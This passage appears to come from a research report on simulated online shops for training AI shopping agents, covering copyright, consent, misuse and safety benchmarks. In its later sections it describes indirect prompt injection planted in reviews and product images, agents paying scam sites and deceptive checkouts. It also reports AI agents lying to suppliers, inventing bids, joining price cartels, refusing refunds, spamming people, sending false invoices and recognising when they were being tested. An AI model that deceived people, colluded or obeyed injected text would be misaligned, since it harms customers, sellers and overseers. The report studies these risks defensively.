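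Removing the logo is therefore worthwhile, but it probably doesn't rule out a successful claim. AGI would be safer if it also rewrote the text, replaced the artwork and changed the colours and layout, while keeping the functions an agent has to learn. These changes would make the site less useful for training an agent to recognise United's own pages.

### The Untied.com case

United had already won a lawsuit in Canada over a site that looked like its own. Jeremy Cooperstock, an engineering professor at McGill University, had for years run Untied.com, which collected complaints about the airline. ABA Journal's *United Sues Over Customer Complaint Website Design* reports that United sued only after he redesigned the site in April 2012 to look more like United's new one. A pop-up message read, "This is not the website of United Airlines", and visitors had to click a button marked "I understand"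 to continue.

United said it wanted to stop Cooperstock from using its logo and design in a way that might confuse customers, not from publishing complaints. Cooperstock said his site was an obvious parody and called the lawsuit an attempt to silence criticism.

In *United Airlines, Inc. v. Cooperstock* (2017), Judge Michael Phelan of Canada's Federal Court found that Cooperstock had infringed United's trademarks. His site, Untied.com, sold nothing, but giving information and guidance to unhappy passengers also counted as a service. One witness had mistaken Untied.com for United's website, and United did not have to show that most visitors would do the same. Cooperstock had added a frown to United's globe design, but parody is no defence to trademark infringement in Canada.

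The copyright ruling is more relevant to replicas. Phelan worked through it in this order:

1. United's website was original, because designing it took skill and judgment. Cooperstock had admitted this.
2. Cooperstock had copied from it. He admitted that he meant to "mimic" the site, and Phelan saw no other reason for the similar colours, fonts and layout.
3. He had copied a substantial part, including the whole logo and globe with small changes. He also admitted that the overall layouts were similar.
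4. Canada's fair-dealing exception allows copying for certain purposes, including parody. Untied.com met the definition of parody, because it evoked United's site, differed from it noticeably and mocked the airline.
5. The copying also had to be fair, and it wasn't. Phelan found that Cooperstock's real purpose was to punish or defame United. Cooperstock had copied the entire home page and made it available to anyone online, although a different design could have served his aims.

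In the Federal Court's *United Airlines, Inc. and Jeremy Cooperstock* (2017), Phelan declared that Cooperstock had infringed United's trademarks and copyright, and granted United an injunction and its legal costs. Cooperstock strongly disagreed and planned to appeal, according to rdnewsNOW's *Montreal passenger rights advocate loses legal round in court battle against United* (2017).

United could use the ruling to argue that removing a logo is not enough, because Phelan also considered colours, fonts and layout. But the site he was judging still had the logo. The academic summary *First application of the Canadian parody exception* gives confusion as the reason the copyright exception failed, so a court might be more lenient with a replica that no customer would mistake for the original.

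Cooperstock's admissions weaken the case as a precedent because they left Phelan with no serious dispute to decide over whether copyright protects a web page's layout. AGI would probably contest that point. A Canadian decision also doesn't bind American courts, and Phelan warned that the two countries' exceptions differ. In Canada, a builder must first show that the copying was for a listed purpose. Research and education are on the list, so a university that builds a replica would start from a better position there than a company that sells one.

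Phelan's questions about fairness are still useful to builders elsewhere. A copy on a private server spreads the original design less widely than one on the open web. A builder should also ask whether a different design would work as well, which it probably would for general practice.

Keeping a copy private reduces the trademark risk in particular, since no customer sees the logo. Publishing an AI-generated site that carries a famous brand is riskier. In the New York case, Sookman reports, the judge allowed a claim to proceed that AI output had harmed famous trademarks by attaching them to content their owner had not produced. The ruling doesn't establish that the output was unlawful.

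### Can a reader identify an anonymised shop?

An anonymised shop avoids many of these problems because its builder copies neither the brand nor the products. ShopGym's agents write the specification without names, and other agents build the shop from it. Savadikar and colleagues choose invented store and supplier names from a fixed list that they screened for clashes with existing brands.

This resembles clean-room design, an old method in the software industry. One team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the program writes new code from the description. The separation helps show that the second team didn't copy. It is less convincing when a language model writes the new code, because its training data may include the original store's pages.

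The method protects a builder against claims of copying better than it hides the merchant's identity. Savadikar and colleagues say of the cookware specification that "only structural and behavioral facts remain". Yet some of those facts are distinctive. Besides the endorsement by a celebrity chef and the exact numbers of products and collections, the document mentions:

- more than 50,000 customer reviews
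- a lifetime warranty
- a group of five professional chefs who advise the brand
- a signed message from the founder
- seasonings and branded clothing as well as cookware
- the names of several companies that supply the site's software.

Each detail fits other shops too, but few shops are likely to fit them all. Suppose that 2,000 shops sell premium cookware, one in 100 has a celebrity chef and one in ten offers a lifetime warranty. If these features were independent, the number of shops with both would be:

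2,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 2

These figures are invented, but they show how quickly ordinary facts can narrow a search. Someone who knows the cookware market could probably guess the shop from the description, then check the specification's exact price range against the shop's public catalogue. This gets harder as the merchant changes its prices and products, though an archived copy of the site might still match.

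Under the GDPR, information about a person is anonymous only if nobody can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used, including combining it with other information. The GDPR does not protect companies, so the merchant couldn't complain under it. By the same test, though, the published specification is probably not anonymous, even with the names removed.

The harm to the merchant is probably small, because the facts were already public. But a merchant may not like having its site, including its flaws, described in a research paper. A merchant that took part because it was promised anonymity would also have reason to feel misled if its customers or competitors could recognise the shop.

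ShopGym's published example tasks also retain some original details. One names a real brand of cat litter, and another quotes a Lithuanian banner about free delivery. Many shops sell the cat litter, so the brand doesn't identify a shop. The banner is more revealing, since anyone can search for its exact wording.

Savadikar and colleagues propose having several language models flag revealing details for a person to check before building starts. The cookware example suggests that reviewers should look for unusual combinations of facts as well as names.

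Rounding the figures would make the merchant harder to identify, and the builder's agents don't need the exact ones. The specification could use "about 150 products" and "prices from under $1 to several thousand dollars". The researchers could also leave the most distinctive facts out of the published version, or merge several stores so that no single merchant matches the result.

### Real products in the twin shops

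The twin shops need more caution because they keep the live stores' real products and look. Their names and contact details are invented, but a search for a few exact product titles could still lead to the original store. These titles may also include other companies' trademarks. If a twin contains the original descriptions and photographs, the builder has copied material that copyright probably protects.

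Savadikar and colleagues do not report asking the merchants for consent to copy their products into the twins or to explore their stores for the anonymised shops, though they may have had permission. They also do not say whether the three stores are Shopify's customers. If they are, Shopify's contracts with them could be relevant.

Even a platform's permission may not cover everything on its site. ShopSimulator had Taobao's permission to use its data, but the photographs in a listing may belong to the seller, a manufacturer or a photographer, and the platform can only pass on the rights it has received.

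Savadikar and colleagues say they do not release raw data or original commercial assets from the source stores. That matters because a claim of fair use is stronger for a private copy made for a short experiment than for a public copy, since the private copy can't divert customers or spread a merchant's photographs. The EU's research exception for automated analysis may also help, but it is unclear whether it covers rebuilding a working shop.

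The paper tells other users of ShopGym to respect website terms, robots.txt files "where relevant", copyright and local law. It doesn't tell them to ask the merchant for permission. Asking seems a reasonable minimum for a twin, since the builder needs only a few stores and copies far more from each than for an anonymised shop.

### Advice on permission, and what builders do

Chae and colleagues give stricter advice. They recognise that recreating websites could raise concerns about intellectual property and terms of service, and encourage "cloning only websites for which permission is granted" or using templates the builder has made.

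They also report using VeriEnv to copy 149 real websites, including those of Target, Best Buy, CarMax and CVS, and do not report permission from any of the companies. They may have obtained some, but permission from all 149 would have been hard to get and worth mentioning. More likely, they didn't follow their own advice, or meant it for people who use the system after them.

Their instructions to the coding agent also encourage close copying. They call for a "production-ready clone", and an agent that followed them fully would include the company's name and logo. However, the agent is meant to take photographs from Unsplash, a free stock image site, so it doesn't need the merchants' own pictures. This avoids one of the clearest copyright problems.

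In defence of Chae and colleagues, asking every company would take a long time, and many would refuse or never answer. The copies run without access to outside networks, so customers can't come across them during training. The case for asking would be stronger if the researchers released the copied sites, because others could then put them online. They plan to release code and resources but don't say whether these include all the sites.

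The researchers also didn't need close copies for much of their work, because they tested the agents on other websites, where an agent could pass without knowing what CVS looks like. They could have told the coding agent to change the names, logos and colours while keeping the functions, and would probably have lost little. A builder who does need a close copy, to train an agent for one particular site, has only one company to ask for permission rather than 149.

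### Why merchants care about consent

Merchants may object to copying even when their pages are public and the copier says it will bring them business. Some objected to Amazon's Shop Direct, a feature launched in February 2025 that shows other retailers' products in Amazon's search results. For some of these products, Amazon also offers Buy for Me, in which an AI agent places the customer's order on the retailer's website. Buy for Me grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than 500,000 by November 2025.

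Some retailers didn't know they were included in Amazon's AI shopping tool until orders arrived from unfamiliar "buyforme.amazon" email addresses. After Angie Chua, who runs Bobo Design Studio, complained about this on Instagram, more than 180 businesses came forward with similar experiences, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping* (2026). Hitchcock Paper, a Virginia company, received orders for a stress ball that it doesn't sell.

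Merchants complained about more than errors. PPC Land reports that Amazon's listings showed old prices and out-of-stock products, so a merchant had to lose money on an order or disappoint a new customer. The anonymous email addresses made it hard to help customers or build a relationship with them. One retailer objected to having to sell through "a platform we made a conscious decision not to be part of". Better data would correct the prices but wouldn't satisfy a merchant who had chosen to stay off Amazon.

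Amazon says that the programmes help businesses reach new customers and increase sales, and that they have received positive feedback. It told The Information, a technology news site, that Buy for Me is an experiment and that retailers can leave at any time. eWeek reports that they can do so by email, though PPC Land says that sellers cannot opt out. The stronger objection is that merchants have to discover a listing before they can request its removal. Many of the retailers wanted Amazon to ask them first.

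Amazon's position is also awkward because it objects when other companies' agents use its store without permission. The two situations differ legally, since Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is largely about customers' private accounts, but a small retailer may think the same principle applies to both.

A simulated shop causes much less trouble than Shop Direct. It takes no real orders, so nobody has to tell a customer that the product they ordered doesn't exist. But a public copy with real products could still mislead people who found it through a search engine, especially if its prices were out of date. Its operators should clearly label it as a simulation and ask search engines not to list it.

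A merchant might also object to helping developers train shopping agents at all. The agents could bring in sales, but they could also send customers to cheaper competitors or keep them from visiting the merchant's pages. Some merchants will welcome the agents despite these risks, but a builder can't tell which ones from the fact that their pages are public.

A useful request for consent would therefore explain what the builder wants to copy, whether anyone outside the project will see it, and whether the copy will be used for a single test or to train commercial agents. A merchant might agree to let a university describe its menus and filters but refuse to let a company copy its catalogue. The builder should also say whether readers could work out which shop it was.

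## Abusive buying, scraping and deceptive selling

A program that can find a product, fill a cart and check out is useful to shoppers, but also to people who abuse shops. Savadikar and colleagues accept that work like theirs may indirectly lead to stronger agents, and name five ways these could be misused: unauthorised browsing automation, large-scale scraping, spammy shopping, inventory manipulation and deceptive commercial activity. They don't define these or give examples. People were doing all five before AI agents could shop.

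### Five misuses with a history

Unauthorised browsing automation means using a program to browse a site whose owner has refused permission. Amazon accuses Perplexity of this, although an appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of hacking law.

Large-scale scraping is the automatic copying of far more data than any customer would need. Between November 2019 and July 2020, a software developer in China collected more than 1.1 billion pieces of user information from Taobao, including phone numbers, before Alibaba noticed. A court sentenced the developer and the developer's employer to more than three years in prison. A scraper that only copies prices does much less harm, though it can still slow down a small shop's site.

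Spammy shopping could mean any large number of orders or messages from customers who don't want the goods. In one established form, called brushing, a seller arranges fake orders to make a product look popular. In 2017, a Hangzhou court ordered the operator of Shatui, a website that matched sellers with people willing to place fake orders, to pay Alibaba about 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000).

Inventory manipulation means keeping stock from ordinary customers, either by buying it for resale or by leaving it in carts that reserve it. A 2016 report by New York's attorney general describes a ticket broker who bought 1,012 tickets for one U2 concert in a minute, although the seller had announced a limit of four.

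Deceptive commercial activity is the broadest of the five and includes fake reviews. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site. It accused Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon, of paying a website to post fake favourable reviews.

### What US law prohibits

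The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep their queues fair. The FTC first enforced it in 2021, against three New York brokers who had used automated software and hundreds of fake accounts. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

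The Act covers only tickets to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't help a shop that sells trainers or games consoles. Since 2018, members of Congress have proposed extending it to other products. The Act also has an exception for research into weaknesses in sellers' defences, which should protect someone who tests a ticket queue to make it more secure.

The FTC's rule on fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and the FTC says this includes reviews written by AI. A business that knowingly breaks the rule risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

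Neither law is specifically about AI agents. An agent that buys one ticket for its user, within the seller's limit, breaks neither. If an agent opened 50 accounts to get around the limit, a court would probably hold the person running it responsible.

### Copied storefronts and phishing pages

People can use copied storefronts to defraud shoppers, shops can deceive agents, and agents can deceive customers, suppliers or competitors.

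Wu and colleagues document a copied storefront from 2026. The top result of a Google search for a television on wheels was a sponsored listing priced at A$124.25. After about a second, the advertisement's page redirected to a shop at a different address, which used the name of the supermarket ALDI. The shop displayed invented trust certificates and counters suggesting that stock was running out. ALDI didn't sell such a television, a fact that appeared in Google's AI summary on the same results page.

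A research replica can contain many of the same parts. The copies that Chae and colleagues made with VeriEnv, for example, usually have working login and sign-up forms. The code of such a replica and that of a phishing page, which imitates a company to steal passwords or card details, could be almost identical. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Responsible replica | Phishing page |
|---|---|---|
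| Name | Invented, or clearly marked as a test | The real company's, often with a similar web address |
| Hosting | A private network, or a public page with a clear warning | The open web, promoted by advertisements or messages |
| Data | Invented accounts, with nothing sent to a third party | Real passwords and card details, sent to the fraudster |

Where a site sends visitors' data matters most, because that is what harms victims. Visitors can't see where their data goes, so the site's name and hosting have to prevent accidents.

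VeriEnv's copies are hosted safely during training, because they run without access to outside networks. Their naming is riskier, since the instructions call for a close clone, which could carry the real site's name. If someone put a copy on the open web, its sign-up form would probably save whatever visitors typed, even if nobody had changed the code or intended fraud. REAL's imitation of Amazon is safer in this respect, because it keeps its data in the visitor's browser.

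A builder can reduce the risk further by supplying test accounts instead of a sign-up form and by having the site discard anything that looks like a real card number. Since 2024, a separate FTC rule in the United States has prohibited posing as a business, so using a replica to deceive customers would be illegal even if building it was legal.

Easily built replicas probably help fraudsters less than their realism suggests. A phishing page needs a convincing picture and a form, but not a working search box or order history. Fraudsters already reuse their own templates, so when Wu and colleagues chose scams to rebuild, they had to keep only one site per template or campaign. A fraudster with a replica would still need a web address, a way to attract victims and a way to receive the money.

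An anonymised shop can't impersonate a known company, but a fraudulent seller doesn't always need a famous brand. Someone could connect a real payment form to one of these shops, take payment and never send the goods. However, opening an ordinary online store with a standard template would take less work than adapting research software.

### Agents in fraudulent shops

Browsers don't reliably protect an agent from such sites. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing websites, and takes an average of 4.5 days to flag those.

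Wu and colleagues tested how agents handle scams using the rebuilt scam sites in ScamWorld, which include fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. Each task sends an agent to one of these sites with an ordinary request, such as buying a product or booking a rental. The site shows a sign of the fraud before the final step. The site's log records whether the agent paid or gave away the information, regardless of what the agent told its user.

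Six models took the bait in 11% to 35% of their attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna did best and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worst. The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money:

| Type of scam | Agents went ahead |
|---|---|
| Requests for payment | 28% |
| Requests for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet | 2% |

Among the payment scams, sellers that never deliver fooled the agents in 31% of attempts.

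The agents could usually recognise the scams that had deceived them. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the fraudulent sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned why a rental site wanted it to send a private person a $150 deposit that, under the site's terms, would not count towards the rent, but it then sent the money.

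When agents explained why they had continued despite a concern, they usually cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any unexpected fee below it, while others read the same request as a limit on what they could do and stopped. These explanations may not be the real causes, but they suggest that an agent should check with the user whenever a site adds a fee or names a new payee.

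A warning that some sites may be scams helped a great deal, as the earlier comparison showed. It lowered the completion rate on legitimate sites by only three percentage points, a small loss for most shoppers.

These rates don't show how often an agent will lose money on the open web. For about half of the scam sites, the researchers had to add the telltale claim or condition, and real fraudsters may hide it better. Several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, are also their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. The study didn't test human shoppers, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

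### Manipulative designs

A shop can mislead customers without being an outright fraud. In 2023, the European Commission found manipulative practices in 148 of the 399 online shops it examined.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested agents on deceptive designs. Their tool, WebDecept, changes the pages of an existing simulated shop while the agent is using it. It can show a pop-up, redirect a link, add an unwanted item to the cart or raise the total at checkout. They gave five agents 45 shopping tasks, with seven kinds of deception and two sets of safety instructions. One set only warned that websites might not be trustworthy, while the other gave detailed rules, such as checking that the total equals the prices plus shipping and tax.

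The table shows how often two of the agents acted unsafely once they reached the deception. Clicking the pop-up counts as unsafe, as does continuing to checkout with the wrong cart or total.

| Deception | GPT-5.1, warning | GPT-5.1, rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 0% | 0% | 62% | 41% |
| Pop-up tailored to the task | 2% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
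| Redirected link | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Item added to the cart | 100% | 11% | 100% | 27% |
| Total raised by 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results show that resistance to one trick is a poor predictor of resistance to another. GPT-5.1 ignored almost every pop-up but paid the inflated total every time, even when told to check it. It noticed the overcharge more often when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount.

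With the detailed rules, GPT-5.1 bought fewer unwanted items but completed only 9% of the tasks in which the shop added one, down from 53%. The agent could often have removed the item and carried on, as it sometimes did against its instructions.

Checking a total is simple arithmetic, so it makes little sense to rely on a language model for it. The harness could add up the cart with an ordinary program and ask the user before paying any unexplained difference. To catch a redirected link, which this check would miss, the harness could also compare the link's address with the shop's before the agent follows it.

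### StakeBench: attacks without victims

Other people can also put deceptive material in an honest shop. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a product review, and the agent treats them as part of its task.

Testing this on a live marketplace would be wrong even if the agent bought nothing, because the researchers would have to post fake reviews, which could damage a real seller and mislead real customers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Who Pays the Price?* by using WebArena's simulated shop, where the sellers and customers are invented and a malicious purchase only changes the shop's database.

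Their test, StakeBench, classifies attacks by who suffers:

- The user may buy the wrong product or lose private information.
- A seller may receive bad ratings or have orders cancelled.
- The platform may lose control over what agents are allowed to do, or find them stuck in pointless loops.

StakeBench has 264 cases, made by applying 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories. Wang, Li and colleagues ran every case three times on each of four agent set-ups, for 3,168 runs. In the indirect attacks, they limited the attacker to material that an ordinary reviewer or seller could control.

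Indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the set-up. Judging an agent only by whether it finished the shopping would miss many of them, so StakeBench asks two questions about each run:

| | User's task completed as intended | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | The agent is robust | The attack causes trouble without reaching its goal |
| **Attack succeeds** | The harm is hidden | Both the user's task and the target suffer |

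Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one run in five. For example, an agent might buy the right type of product but pick the one the attacker wanted to promote, and the customer would have no obvious reason to complain. Attacks on sellers succeeded more often, in 57% to 60% of runs, and the sellers had not chosen to use an agent.

A simulated shop also lets researchers change one thing at a time without misleading real shoppers. Wang, Li and colleagues added false promotional claims to the picture of one pack of Diet Pepsi and changed nothing else. Agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, they chose it 23% of the time. This was a small experiment with 2025 models, but it suggests that removing suspicious text from reviews won't be enough.

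### Agents that deceive for profit

The third form of deception comes from the agent itself, and most of the evidence is about agents that sell. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine to test whether they could run a business over a long period. The models of the time often lost track of orders and deliveries.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with customers. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, with no credit for honesty.

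Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds details about Opus 5.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
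| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined price cartels and ignored complaints |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda. The model was paying $1.35 and had asked for the lower price without success. The new supplier matched the invented quote. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lied to customers about refunds, according to Inc.

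Deception isn't necessary for a high score, since the most successful model never lied. Newer models don't always behave better than older ones. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times but never took part. The GPT models got worse, and GPT-6 Sol was the first of them that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

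A model might lie in a simulation because it has inferred that nobody will get hurt. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) is a useful comparison because its agents dealt with real people. The company gave seven models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails, billed strangers $12,431 and earned nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent invoices for work it had not done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, scraped about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but only after people had received them.

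The instruction to make as much money as possible probably encouraged this conduct, and losing money may make it worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing automated crime, studies simulated businesses run by agents. It reports that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them, and that the choices are often harmful.

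These agents are still poor at business outside a simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets them run companies with live websites. One company, which offers same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Incompetence limits how much an agent can earn from deception, but the people it invoices can still be harmed.

A shopping agent works under different instructions, so these results don't establish that it would lie for its user, but it could have similar incentives. An agent told to get the lowest price might invent a competitor's offer, and one told to get a refund might falsely say that a parcel never arrived. A simulated shop with a customer-service chat would be a good place to test this, but ShopGym doesn't have a chat.

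### Which safeguards bind only cooperative users

Savadikar and colleagues list several safeguards for ShopGym. They work well against accidents, but someone who has the software and wants to misuse it can get around most of them:

| Safeguard | How an uncooperative user could avoid it |
|---|---|
| Mocked checkout and disabled login | Edit the shop's code |
| Invented brand names from a screened list | Replace the list with real names |
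| Instructions to leave identifying details out of the specification | Change the instructions |
| A request to respect site terms, robots.txt and copyright | Ignore it |
| Withholding the original stores' raw data | Collect the data from the stores again |

The researchers acknowledge that leaving out the original brand is a default policy, not a restriction built into the system. They allow real brands to be used with authorisation, but software can't check whether a brand's owner has given permission.

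All the safeguards in the table apply to the shop or how people build it, so none of them restrains an agent after training. An agent that has only used mocked checkouts can still press the buy button in a live shop if its user tells it to.

Stopping someone who doesn't cooperate depends on other people. Merchants can limit purchases and block suspicious visitors, web hosts can remove fake shops, and banks can refuse payments. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an abusive customer's account, but it can't do this to someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model privately.

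### The argument against publishing

Someone who thinks researchers should keep simulated shops private could argue as follows:

1. Published simulated shops make agents better at using real ones.
2. The skills that agents learn there are useful for abuse.
3. People who want to abuse shops don't already have those abilities and couldn't easily get them elsewhere.
4. The benefits for defence don't make up for the added harm.

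If all four premises are true, publication does more harm than good.

Practice on simulated sites carries over to live ones to some extent, which supports the first premise. But one public collection adds little to the capabilities of the largest AI companies, which can buy private replicas or build their own. Publication probably matters most for small open-weight models, which are also the hardest to supervise.

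The second premise is true of some skills. Searching, filtering and filling a cart are the same whether the buyer wants one jacket or 500. Bulk buyers also need speed, many accounts and payment cards, and ways around the shop's defences. Agents can't learn any of this in ShopGym's shops, since they have no login or real payment. ShopGym's internal test limits allow about three steps a minute, while the broker who wanted U2 tickets bought more than 1,000 in one minute. Agents will get faster and can work in parallel, but speed is a simple script's greatest advantage over them.

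Simple bots are also the main objection to the third premise, because the ticket broker in 2014 and the Taobao scraper in 2019 did not need a modern AI agent. A script is still the better tool for copying a million prices. The top 2025 entry on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about 57 cents per task, and a script can read a page for a tiny fraction of that.

The objection is weaker for abuse that used to require human labour. A script stops working when a shop moves a button, but an agent can look for it. Small merchants have had some protection because writing a separate script for each of 10,000 small shops would rarely be worthwhile. A general agent could reduce that protection. Agents can also write a different message to each customer-service department, which is useful for making false refund claims. For these kinds of abuse, varied simulated shops might give real help to someone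 who lacked the time or skill to write the software.

The fourth premise is the weakest. WebDecept and StakeBench exist because earlier researchers published simulated shops for others to use. Testing the same attacks on live shops would have harmed real people, and without any tests, developers would know less about what to fix. ScamWorld also produced a simple improvement, a one-sentence warning.

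Publishing attacks needs more justification than publishing a shop. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that StakeBench gives attackers little help, because its attacks require only an ordinary participant's access and follow patterns already described in other research. The argument is reasonable, though they have an interest in releasing their work. ScamWorld's sites are also less useful to a fraudster than they might seem, because the researchers made sure a sign of the fraud is visible before the victim pays.

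Another risk of publication, which the argument leaves out, is that models may learn about the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from the published paper. The model suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. Researchers can limit this by publishing some shops and keeping others private for the final test.

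There is therefore a strong case for publishing anonymised shops, which have many defensive uses and give fraudsters little that they couldn't get from a standard store template. The case is weaker for a close replica with a real company's name and a working sign-up form, or for software that produces such replicas on request. A builder could share those only with identified researchers, as long as merchants and security teams can get access too. A determined fraudster could still make a copy, but wouldn't be given one that is ready to use.
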